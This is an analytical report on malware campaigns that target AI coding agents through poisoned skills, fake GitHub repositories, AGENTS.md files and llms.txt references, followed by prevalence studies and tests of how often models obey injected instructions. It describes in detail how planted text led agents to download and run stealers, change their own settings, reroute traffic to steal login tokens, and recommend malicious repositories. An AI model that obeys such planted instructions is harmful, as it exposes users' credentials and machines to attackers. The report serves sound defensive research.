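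These counts overlap, so their sum would overstate the total. Koi has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells software that checks what employees install, but several companies analysed the campaign separately, so there is little doubt that it existed. The damage is much less clear. Koi gives no number of victims, and the closest indication of the campaign's reach is Levi's figure of about 6,880 downloads for the nine skills.

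The campaign continued after Koi reported the skills to ClawHub. Unit 42 found skills published in May that still carried the ClawHavoc payload. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Acronis, which found stealers, trojans and cryptocurrency miners in OpenClaw skills. Acronis's total is lower than Koi's February total, so the two must have used different samples or definitions.

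### A Mac infected through Cursor

The clearest evidence of a completed theft comes from one computer. On 23 April 2026 Field Effect, a security company that monitors its customers' machines, noticed an agent in the Cursor editor downloading and running a file from an untrusted source. The agent session was running Claude Code, and the file led to AMOS.

The attacker deceived the user, who then had the agent download and run the program. The download address had appeared earlier in a ClickFix campaign that used fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code, so the user was probably looking for help with a problem.

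First a script checked the Mac's memory and hardware for signs of a virtual machine, which researchers often use to study malware. It found none, and a second script asked for the user's password in a fake system window that would reappear until the password was correct. Besides the data that AMOS usually takes, the script copied SSH keys (which programmers use to log into servers) and login files for Amazon's and Google's clouds. It packed everything into an archive and uploaded it in two pieces. Less than two minutes passed between the first download and the upload. The malware then installed another program, disguised as part of macOS, that would keep running on the machine.

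Field Effect attributes all the malicious commands, including the copying of files, to the Cursor agent, probably because the malware ran as a child process of the agent. This attribution makes the theft hard to spot in a log, because coding agents routinely download scripts and read many files in quick succession. The user also kept using the session during the theft, so the log mixes harmless commands with the attacker's.

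An agent ran this attack, but the user gave it the instruction, as in Anthropic's internal exercise with the emailed prompt. Field Effect sells the monitoring that caught the attack and describes only this one incident. However, its report includes a log from a real victim's computer, which the reports on large campaigns lack.

### FakeGit

FakeGit is older than the local agents it now exploits. For years its operators have published copied or invented projects on GitHub whose downloads are malware. *AgentBaiting* (2026), published on 20 July by Island, a company that makes a browser for businesses, traces about 7,600 of these repositories to some 6,600 GitHub profiles. Around 1,400 of the repositories were related to AI, and more than 800 posed as skills or as MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools. The number of new AI-related repositories grew in March 2026 and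 peaked in April at nearly 300.

The operators worked hard to look established. One fake copied a collection of Claude skills that has more than 67,000 stars on GitHub. The copy had 63 stars, enough to pass at a glance. One profile differed by a single character from a known developer's. Another repository offered an MCP server with 263 tools for Databricks, a data platform used in large companies, but the download contained no Databricks software.

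It contained a Windows launcher, a renamed program for running scripts, and a long scrambled script posing as a text file. Together they form SmartLoader, malware that installs other malware. According to a Derp.ca analysis of other FakeGit samples, which Island cites, SmartLoader looks up its control server in a record on a public blockchain, schedules itself to run again, and installs StealC. StealC steals browser passwords, cookies, active sessions, and credentials for email and remote access, and it also takes screenshots.

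The operators wrote their README files for people, who were supposed to download the archive, unpack it and run the program. An assistant that searches the web can also find such a file and pass its instructions on to the user, which would make this an agent-relayed attack. Island named this AgentBaiting and got Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT to find malicious repositories in its own tests, but it didn't identify a real user who received the malware that way. So far, the evidence from outside the laboratory is of ordinary fake downloads under AI-related names.

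Public catalogues of skills and MCP servers made the fakes easier to find. Island counted more than 600 listings on sites including LobeHub, Glama and MCP Market, some of which reproduced the attacker's README and download link. Island couldn't determine whether the operators submitted the listings or the sites picked them up automatically. Of the fake skills and servers, 62% were for company or developer use. Targeting these users makes sense because people who connect agents to company databases usually have valuable data on their computers. The fake connector never needs the access it asks for, since the stealer takes the data from the computer.

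FakeGit also has the largest figure reported for these attacks, more than 14 million downloads. That total covers only about 200 of the repositories, because GitHub publishes download counts for files in a project's release section but not for archives stored inside the project. The most popular examples that Island lists are a web-page parser, a résumé reader and an image generator, so the total includes more than fake skills. Island doesn't report how many infections resulted.

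### Cloned skills that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs, almost day by day, the July 2026 campaign behind the 1.7 million installs on skills.sh.

On 2 July someone using the name Karli created a GitHub organisation that imitated the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied the whole project, including its skills. By 5 July the skills were on the registry skills.sh, still clean. On 11 July Karli put a malicious setup document in seven places in the project. That day the leading skill was eighth on the registry's trending list. Zenity Labs found the skills late on 1 August, while running a large batch of skills in a test environment before a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

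The text in this case addressed the agent. The main skill files described legitimate tasks and told the agent to read the setup document only if it had to install or start Paperclip. Many skills split their instructions across files like this to keep the model's input short. The setup document claimed that its procedure was the only supported one and warned against the genuine package. An agent that followed it downloaded a script from Karli's server, ran it and deleted it.

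The script searched 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine and 108 on Windows. It collected keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent everything to the same server. Zenity's own report shows that the script gathered this data, so the campaign did use malware, although TechRadar's account suggests that the agents gathered it themselves. The malware targeted files that developers leave unencrypted, and its list of targets doesn't include browser password stores.

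As well as the text, Karli used code to deliver the same kind of script. From 6 July, code in the copied project fetched it when someone used certain Paperclip functions, and from 30 July the project's installer fetched it automatically. Karli also uploaded two packages containing a stealer to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Other researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one, whereas the skills trended on and off for three weeks.

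Zenity sells security for agents, but the removal by two other companies supports its account. Its test machines also received the live script from the attacker's server. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* distinguishes installs from victims, whose number is unknown, while TechRadar's headline uses the word "victims".

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

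In October 2026 the company Forever Security, which monitors AI agents, stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package called function-color. The package came from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Blocking a known malicious package is routine, but Forever's researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet investigated this case because of where the instruction to install it had come from, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

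The attack came from an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file was written to look like ordinary engineering guidelines and was aimed at Codex. Nobody knew how it got there. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reports that Forever stopped the attack before it did real damage.

Forever's explanation, published on 22 October according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026), is that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click from the user. The operating system asks before running a downloaded program, but it doesn't do this for a text file, since text doesn't run. However, an agent started in that folder reads a file named AGENTS.md as guidance. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried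 a demonstration page and received a harmless file. So the route works, though this doesn't prove that the customer's file arrived that way.

According to Clubic, half of Forever's customers started a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times.

The researchers then repeated the attack, mostly with a stand-in for the malware that only opened a calculator. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. Given any task in that folder, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90% of attempts. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command.

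Claude Code was harder to fool, and Weizman and Samet wrote a file for it with a different aim. The file got the agent to send its traffic through their server in about half the tests. Each request carried the user's login token, which they could use to take over the account. Because the researchers wrote this file themselves, only the Codex file is evidence of what criminals do.

Of these cases, this is the clearest example of indirect prompt injection against a local agent on a real user's computer, because the agent tried to install the package even though the user hadn't asked for it or passed on any instructions. However, it was one attempt on one machine, reported by the company whose product stopped it.

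### TrojanPony

TrojanPony barely uses persuasion, though it looks similar to the earlier skill campaigns. Between 26 July and 1 August 2026, a GitHub account published altered versions of popular Claude Code skills, according to Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir*. One of the originals, ponytail, gets the agent to write as little code as possible. The account described the copies as improved versions. They did what the originals did but also contained a hidden Windows program.

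AIR Security, which discovered the campaign, wrote about it in late November, and Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* follows its account of the infection. One skill's installation command starts a program, while another skill starts it each time someone calls the tool. The program is a renamed but genuine, signed copy of the updater for the text editor Notepad++. It loads a library file from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. The library sets Microsoft Defender to ignore certain folders, then installs MopsStealer under the name of a real Windows component. MopsStealer survives restarts and downloads further modules, including one that steals credentials.

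An agent might well run the installation command in such a case, but the attacker doesn't have to deceive it with any text, because the user asked for the skill and the malware comes with it. Training a model to resist strange instructions therefore wouldn't apply here.

AIR counted 487 public repositories on 26 November. Tamindir gives the breakdown:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---:|
| Copies of the fake skills | 413 |
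| Automated copies of a supposed PC version of the game GTA VI | 50 |
| The original of that fake game | 1 |
| A developer's genuine repositories, altered by the attacker | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop programs | 3 |

Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026) notes that the figure of 413 copies counts repositories, not infected computers or people. The copies are forks, which a GitHub user makes by pressing a button, without running the program. They stayed online after the attacker's account had disappeared. Automated accounts can also make forks, and 50 of them copied the fake game within seven minutes. AIR thinks the attacker bought most of the 2,482 stars that five of the fake skills had collected.

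At least one developer was affected. The attacker used the developer's stolen access token to plant the malware in that person's 20 repositories. The theft alone doesn't show whether MopsStealer took the token.

IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) reports that nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. One copy was on skills.sh on 26 November and had passed three security checks. Infobae reports that it was still there three days later.

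### Smaller and less certain cases

Some other reports describe the same methods on a smaller scale or with weaker evidence.

The software firm CodingEagles reports in its *Post-mortem* (2026), dated 4 June, that a malicious npm package used prompt injection to hijack the firm's coding agent and spread malicious code across more than eight of its projects. The firm links the package to PolinRider, a campaign it attributes to North Korea. Victims rarely publish such accounts, so this one is valuable, but it gives only the firm's interpretation of the incident.

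In the case that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink, an agent helped add malware without any sign of an injected instruction. VPN Central's *Claude-assisted commit adds PromptMink malware to crypto trading agent* describes a change to a crypto-trading project on 28 February 2026 that lists Claude Opus as co-author. The change added a package that looked useful, and npm automatically installed a second package it depended on, which stole credentials. The attackers designed the first package to appeal to both developers and coding agents, so it is hard to say which of them was fooled here.

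Criminals have also distributed existing malware through skills. VPN Central's *Fake OpenClaw DeepSeek skill uses AI agent workflows to install Remcos RAT* describes a fake skill that installed the remote-control program Remcos and another piece of malware, GhostLoader. ThreatDown found the operators of GachiLoader doing something similar. Neither report shows how many people installed the skills. The CyberSec Guru's *Claude-Provided Malware Link Leads to Hack* relays one person's account of an infection through a link that Claude supplied. Nobody has independently confirmed the account.

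One variant needs no malicious text. Many companies publish a file called llms.txt on their websites, with setup instructions for AI agents. The security firm Pandex checked 8,565 such files and found 237 references to software packages or web addresses that didn't exist or were free for anyone to claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. An attacker can register one of these names and wait for agents to use it. Someone had already registered a package name listed in the file of Clerk, a company that makes login software, and put malware there. Clerk has fixed the file. It isn't known whether the malware infected anyone, according to Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*.

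Pandex also registered some of the free names itself, with harmless code that reported back. Within an hour it got a signal from a computer at a Fortune 500 company, and several dozen more followed. The agents that ran the installations included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. This is better evidence about agents in real companies than any of the download totals, although the packages did no damage.

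### Injected text or bundled code

A tally of the main cases by what started the malware looks like this:

| Case | Who received the instructions | What started the malware | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc | Person or agent | A false prerequisite in the text | Koi gives no number |
| Mac infected through Cursor | Person, who then used the agent | Instructions the attacker gave the person | One confirmed |
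| FakeGit | Person, possibly through an assistant | Download instructions in the text | Island gives no number |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | Agent | Text in a setup document, and also bundled code | Unknown |
| Downloads-folder file | Agent | Text; Forever blocked the installation | One target, no known theft |
| TrojanPony | Person who chose the skill | Bundled code | One stolen token, source unclear |

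The "Text did the work" category is broader than prompt injection because it includes people who followed the text themselves. The only clear cases of prompt injection on real users' computers are the Downloads-folder case, which failed, and the CodingEagles account. The cloned skills were popular, so they probably produced more such cases, but nobody has shown one.

A more sceptical model can help against an attack written into a setup document. It can't help much against TrojanPony unless the agent inspects the package before installing it, because the only warning sign is a program file in the skill's folder.

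### Why download counts are not infection counts

A download counter goes up by one whenever anyone or anything fetches the file. It doesn't record who fetched it or what happened next. To get from downloads to infections, one would need to know several other things:

$$\text{infections} = D \times u \times v \times s \times r \times b$$

Here *D* is the number of downloads and *u* is the number of separate users' computers per download. The other variables are shares, each taken from the computers left by the one before: *v* is the share that got a malicious version, *s* the share with an operating system the malware runs on, *r* the share on which a person or agent started it, and *b* the share on which nothing blocked it. Suppose a counter shows 100,000 downloads, with one user's computer for every four. If all of those computers got the malicious version, half of them run Windows, a fifth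 of those started the program, and antivirus software stopped it on half of the computers that started it, there are 1,250 infections. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured them for any of these campaigns.

Zenity's figure of 1.7 million installs is the total for a family of skills, several of which showed nearly 300,000 each. Many of them referred to one another and had been in the same repository, so one user could easily have installed all of them and been counted six times. Skills installed before 11 July were clean at the time, and after that date the setup document mattered only if the agent had a reason to open it. FakeGit's 14 million downloads average 70,000 for each of its roughly 200 repositories, which is a lot for obscure projects. Automated traffic may account for some of them, and security researchers who download everything on a registry also raise its counts.

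Counts can also be too low, because thousands of FakeGit's repositories have no public counter, and a text file that a website drops into a folder has none either. Zenity warns that copies of Karli's instructions may remain in other repositories and on users' machines.

Counts of confirmed infections come from companies that monitor computers, and they are far smaller. Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) reports that Elastic, one such company, confirmed 27 information stealer infections on its customers' machines, 12 of which began with ClickFix-style pages. The attackers logged in with the stolen credentials after eight minutes on average. Elastic also saw intruders use Claude Code and the ChatGPT desktop program, but only on computers they had already broken into.

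Zenity Labs advises organisations that suspect they were hit by the cloned skills to search their network logs for data sent to the attacker's server. If they find a match, they should replace the credentials that were within reach, even if they can't be sure the stealer ran. If they have evidence that it ran, they should also treat the agent and its computer as compromised.

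## How common are malicious skills, and do they need prompt injection?

Published figures for the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.1% to 46.8%. The lowest come from researchers who confirmed each case by hand, and the highest from one registry's automatic scanning. The figures also cover different registries and different months.

The earliest counts cover ClawHub in February 2026. Two of them are in Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), the post that uncovered the ClawHavoc campaign. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly the same registry and was written for Snyk, which sells security scanners. The study confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984.

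Other teams used larger collections. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, gathered 98,380 skills from two sites that index public GitHub projects and confirmed 157 as malicious. *MalSkills* (2026), a paper on a detection tool, reports 400 confirmed cases in about 150,000 skills. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills and confirmed 131. The antivirus company ESET had the largest collection, and its *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) counts over 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000. Help Net Security reported that Acronis found more than 575, but without a total from which to calculate a rate.

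| Who counted | Date | Population | Method | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Koi | Early February 2026 | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Audit with an AI agent; a researcher checked each finding | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Continued scanning | 824 | Under 8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February 2026 | 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub | Scanner, then manual review of some flagged skills | 76 | 1.9% |
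| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Pattern search, test runs, two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | Published March 2026 | About 150,000 skills from seven registries | Detection tool, then two reviewers | 400 | 0.27% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 2026 | 134,934 skills from LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh | Detection tool, then two reviewers | 131 | 0.10% |
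| ESET | March to May 2026 | About 900,000 skills from popular repositories | ESET's scanning systems | Over 3,000 | 0.33% |
| Acronis, in Help Net Security | Published 2026 | OpenClaw skills, total unknown | Acronis's own research | Over 575 | Unknown |

### Why the counts differ

ClawHub's rates were so high in February because one campaign flooded a small registry. In most of the groups on Koi's list, the skills' names differ only by a random ending. Outside the campaign's 335 skills, Koi found six malicious ones among the other 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the rates in the much larger collections.

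Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills, far fewer than Koi reported, because they didn't have time to check every flagged skill by hand. They warn that the true total is higher. Their scanner found a critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%, close to Koi's 11.9%. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted a copy under a new name or author as a separate skill.

Copies and mass uploads inflate most of the other totals too. According to Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills*, Acronis's 575 skills came from 13 accounts, two of which published 533 of them. The busier of the two, hightower6eu, also appears in OpenSourceMalware's list of the early attacks, with 353 skills. Much of Acronis's total is therefore probably the first ClawHub wave counted again.

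Counts of malicious skills partly reflect how many a single person uploads. In Liu and colleagues' data, one publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each posed as a different brand, but all contained the same 26 lines of text, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub, and 569 of them came from two accounts. Their method somewhat exaggerates this concentration, because they started from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for more by the same accounts.

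Automatic flags produce the highest figures. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registries' own scanning marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. The team then compared 2,887 flagged cases with the GitHub projects that contained them. For instance, a skill that runs server commands may look alarming alone but make sense inside a project for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. This is a share of the flagged cases, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

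The comparison needs a GitHub project, so it is of little use for skills uploaded straight to ClawHub, as ClawHavoc's operators did with theirs. An attacker can also copy a whole project, as Karli did with Paperclip, so that the skill matches the project around it. The team's score also considers a project's age and popularity, which would help against a recent copy.

Researchers also define "malicious" differently. ESET includes skills for red-teaming, which authorised testers also use. Etteib and colleagues put 80 such skills in a separate class. Counting them as malicious would have raised their total from 131 to 211. ESET also blocked a skill that used the user's own key for Google's Gemini to evaluate videos, because its developers could have changed the instructions and taken the key. Other researchers might have called that skill risky and left it out of their count.

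ESET's block rate fell from 1% in March, when it had scanned 60,000 skills and blocked about 600, to a third of that rate by May. It isn't clear that skills became safer, because the later ones may have come from places where attackers were less active.

Two reviewers read 359 skills that Etteib and colleagues' tool had flagged, and couldn't determine whether 121 of them were malicious. If all 121 were, the rate of malicious skills would rise from 0.10% to 0.19%. The tool also focuses on written instructions and does little to detect malicious program code.

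Liu and colleagues used the most thorough procedure, but their figure is probably also too low. They searched for 14 suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matching skills in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait. Two reviewers then judged the 762 skills that had done something alarming. The team also checked a tenth of the matches it had not confirmed as malicious and found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed. Applying that share to all the unconfirmed matches adds about 80 malicious skills and brings the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the checked skills contained code that waits for a condition that never arose in the 60-second test, and nobody knows how many of those are attacks.

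Some figures have also become inaccurate as publications repeated them. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats Cisco's March statement that ClawHavoc planted over 800 skills, roughly 20% of ClawHub. The 824 skills Koi counted in mid-February were less than 8% of the registry at the time. The 20% may come from dividing Koi's count by the registry's size two weeks earlier, about 4,000 skills. Unit 42 cites a separate Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious.

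I read the table as showing that about one skill in 1,000 to one in 300 was malicious in the large collections of early 2026, and that ClawHub had a much higher rate for a few weeks. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) uses the one-in-300 figure.

These rates don't translate directly into a user's risk. Someone who installs *n* skills at random from a registry where a share *p* is malicious gets at least one malicious skill with probability

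$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Someone who installed ten skills at random would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at ESET's rate, and a 72% chance at Koi's first rate. But people don't choose skills at random. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problem in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, which suggests that popular skills were safer in February. But by July, the malicious Paperclip copies were on that registry's trending list.

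A survey also can't count skills that turn malicious later. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an outsider could take over. Registries still pointed to 121 skills in them, including one with more than 1,000 installs. All of these skills would pass as harmless until somebody took over their repository.

### Is a fake prerequisite a prompt injection?

The studies differ more on how malicious skills work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of their 76 confirmed cases, and malicious code in all of them. They argue that the injected text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject, and the code then does what text alone can't. On this view, skills are a new kind of threat that ordinary malware scanners often miss.

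Snyk's broad definition of prompt injection covers hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose, including attempts to send data away. Snyk sells scanners, so it benefits if older tools look inadequate, but the larger problem is the sample. The same scanner found prompt injection in only 2.6% of all ClawHub skills, or roughly 100, and suspicious downloads in 10.9%, or more than 400. ClawHavoc alone had put over 300 skills with fake prerequisites on the registry by then. Unless Snyk's copy of the registry lacked them, its scanner can't have classed most of them as prompt injection. The 91% therefore describes only the cases Snyk confirmed, and probably doesn't hold for the whole first wave.

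Guo and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their 703 skills. In 607 of them (86.3%), a harmless-looking task depended on a fake prerequisite. They call most of what they found supply-chain abuse in a new setting, "not a new class of attack". (In a supply-chain attack, malware reaches victims through software or components they trust.) To show how little the malware has changed, they cite a skill named math-calculator, which gives an attacker control of the computer. Its code is the same as in an older malicious Python package, apart from the server address.

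They do see a difference in how the malware starts. A malicious Python package usually runs when someone installs or imports it. A skill runs while an agent works on a user's task, so the attacker can present theft as part of the job. For example, the attacker can describe reading credentials as "authentication setup" and collecting files as synchronising the agent's context.

Guo and colleagues also found 12 skills (1.7%) that attacked the agent itself. One changed the agent's settings so that every new session would fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never called the skill again. Two others rewrote the agent's purpose and told it to collect other agents' instructions and spread to them. These have no equivalent in older package malware. Liu and colleagues found similar skills, including one that told the agent to copy every email to the attacker without mentioning it. Another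 sent all of the user's Claude traffic through a server the attacker controlled.

Etteib and colleagues seem to support Guo's side, but their categories can hide the use of prompt injection. They gave each of their 82 hidden malicious skills one primary goal, which was credential theft for 35, malicious installers for 34 and prompt injection for two. An attacker who wants passwords can use prompt injection to get them. One skill counted as credential theft posed as a tool for preparing software for release. Its text, written by a stranger to the user, led the agent to gather every file of secrets in a project and upload the bundle without asking for confirmation.

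In other words, much of the disagreement comes from whether a study counts prompt injection as a means or as an end:

| What the study counted | Study | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Hidden or deceptive instructions in the skill, alongside malicious code | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 91% of 76 |
| A fake prerequisite that the user or agent must install | Guo and colleagues | 86.3% of 703 |
| Text that overrides the agent's rules | Liu and colleagues | 15.3% of 157 |
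| Prompt injection as the skill's main goal | Etteib and colleagues | 2.4% of 82 |
| Control over the agent as the skill's main behaviour | Guo and colleagues | 1.7% of 703 |

The first two rows describe how an attack starts, and the last two describe its purpose. Liu and colleagues' 15.3% falls somewhere between these categories. Most of their skills, 110 of 157, fetched and ran remote code without trying to override the agent's rules. Yet 84.2% of the individual problems they labelled were in the SKILL.md file, and only 8.5% were in program code. The study could therefore support an argument that skills are a language problem or that they are ordinary malware.

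The samples differ too, so definitions don't explain everything. But *MalSkillBench* is inconsistent about whether the same kind of lure counts as prompt injection. Its example of how prompt injection moved from phishing emails into skills is google-workspace, a skill that requires a fake "openclaw-agent" program. Later it reports that prompt injection is nearly absent from its 703 skills, most of which use a prerequisite of this kind. SecurityWeek's coverage of Acronis's findings is similarly inconsistent. It says the attacks don't compromise AI agents but trick users into downloading malicious files, then quotes Acronis on indirect prompt injection, which agents carry out "without user awareness".

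Malicious skills don't need prompt injection if the malware is in the skill's own code, as in TrojanPony. A skill with a fake prerequisite does rely on its text, but that text is a prompt injection only if an agent acts on it, and a person may follow it instead. The SKILL.md file is identical in both cases, so reading it can't determine whether the attack depends on prompt injection.

### Who ran the command?

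The evidence is mixed on whether people or agents start the malware. ClawHavoc's Mac instructions seem written for a person, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe installation instructions directing the agent to install untrusted software. ESET found that 84% of the skills it picked for closer analysis run commands without the user starting them. Many of those skills are legitimate, and the figure shows what they can do but doesn't show who started the malware in any attack. Ou and colleagues cite a summary by CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, which reports that a deceptive DeepSeek skill fooled both developers and agents.

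Settling the question would require records from infected computers, where security software can log which program started another. If the agent's process started the malicious command, the agent ran it, and if a Terminal window started it, a person probably did. These records aren't enough by themselves because they don't show whom the attacker deceived. In the Cursor infection, the log points to the agent, although the attacker had deceived the user.

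The agent's conversation log would fill this gap, since it can show whether the user asked for the download, whether the agent found the instruction in a skill, and whether the agent recommended a command that the user then ran. With the process record as well, investigators could sort infections by whether the agent ran the command, the agent relayed it to the user, or the user followed the instructions without an agent. It would also help to record whether an approval prompt appeared, since a user who clicked through a prompt took part in a different way from one who saw none.

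Researchers could estimate how much of the theft depends on deceiving a model from a few hundred such cases, if they chose cases because the malware ran, whether or not an agent was involved. A company that monitors only agents would miss attacks that don't involve one. Companies that protect ordinary computers are better placed to collect these cases, but their customers would have to agree to share conversation logs, which may contain passwords.

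Laboratory tests can't replace this evidence, even when they use real agents. Guo and colleagues generated thousands of malicious skills and ran them with a coding agent in a container. Their check passed 75.8% of the skills that relied on injected text and 94.5% of those with malicious code. The check was meant to confirm that a skill contained an attack, so a text-based skill also passed if the agent noticed the injection and refused. The 75.8% therefore doesn't measure how often agents obey injected text.

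## How often do agents follow such lures?

Researchers have measured attack success rates from 0% to more than 90%, depending on the model, where the agent finds the text and how many tries the attacker gets. The best models now rarely follow instructions planted in a document or web page. Tests with skills and instruction files, which criminals have used most often, have produced much higher rates, though mostly with older models.

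### Fake human checks for agents

In May 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger built a ClickFix page for an AI agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with control of a computer's mouse and keyboard. When the agent clicked a button on the page, a script copied a command to the clipboard. The agent then followed the page's instructions to open a terminal, paste the command and press Return. It also complied when the page gave the command as plain text for it to type. Rehberger wrote in his Embrace The Red post *AI ClickFix* that the agent rarely refused and that small changes to the page nearly eliminated refusals.

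Guardio, a company that sells browser protection, showed something similar in August 2025 and called it PromptFix. (Rebholz later used the same name for the emailed prompt that Anthropic tested.) Guardio's fake human check contained instructions that were invisible to people but readable by the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Comet clicked the button, and the page downloaded a file, which was harmless in Guardio's test.

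Neither demonstration included a success rate, and the models are more than a year old. Both demonstrations did show that a lure made for people needs few changes to work on an agent. Rehberger's experience with refusals suggests that an agent that refuses one version of a page may accept the next, which is a reason to be careful with every result below.

### Malicious downloads that assistants recommended

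In an agent-relayed attack, the assistant only has to repeat the lure. Island tested this in July 2026 with repositories from FakeGit, the GitHub malware campaign. It asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it. Claude searched the web and opened two repositories, one genuine and one malicious. It recommended the genuine one but offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation steps, including how to click past a security warning. In other runs, Claude looked more closely at the malicious repository, recognised its contents as suspicious and refused to recommend it.

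When a user asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, both found the same malicious repository without being given a link. Gemini put it first, and ChatGPT listed it among three options and called it the best place to start.

Island gives no number of runs, so its tests can't produce a rate. A handful of runs can mislead in either direction. An agent that fails 26% of the time will still get through ten runs without a failure about once in 20 tries, because

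$$(1-0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

An agent that refuses ten times in a row could therefore still be quite dangerous. The same problem affects Trend Micro's comparison of Opus 4.5 with GPT-4o. Island did show that three widely used assistants can find these repositories on their own, and that one assistant's verdict can change from run to run.

### Malicious instructions inside skills

For *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) ran enough tests to compare models. They added malicious instructions to 23 skills and paired them with ordinary user tasks, for 202 combinations. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI then did the tasks with the altered skills installed. One of the four researchers works at Snyk, which sells skill scanners, and the others work at research institutes in Tübingen.

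In 76 combinations the instruction was plainly harmful, such as telling the agent to delete all the user's files or to download and run a script from a stranger's server. One instruction, disguised as a data-security guideline, told the agent to encrypt the user's documents, send the password away and delete the originals, as ransomware does. An agent should refuse all of these whatever the user's situation. The table shows how often each model carried them out.

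| Model | One attempt | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

For the right-hand column, the team put the same instruction at five places in the skill file and counted how many instructions worked at least once. The two columns cover different subsets (82 and 36 injections) and used different judges, so Haiku 4.5 can have a lower figure despite more attempts. Moving the instruction made much more difference than changing the user's task. An attacker can exploit this in a few tries without any skill at wording.

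Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, had the lowest rate, so a more capable model isn't automatically more resistant. However, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both large models, had the next lowest rates.

The other 126 combinations are harder to judge, because the instruction would be acceptable in some settings. One line in a presentation skill tells the agent to back up every document to an outside server, which is good practice if the user's employer runs the server and theft if not. When the agent's instructions didn't settle the question, the attack success rate ranged from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. These should not all be counted as failures, since the user had installed the skill and the instruction might have been genuine. A fake prerequisite is ambiguous in the same way, because agents do have to install things.

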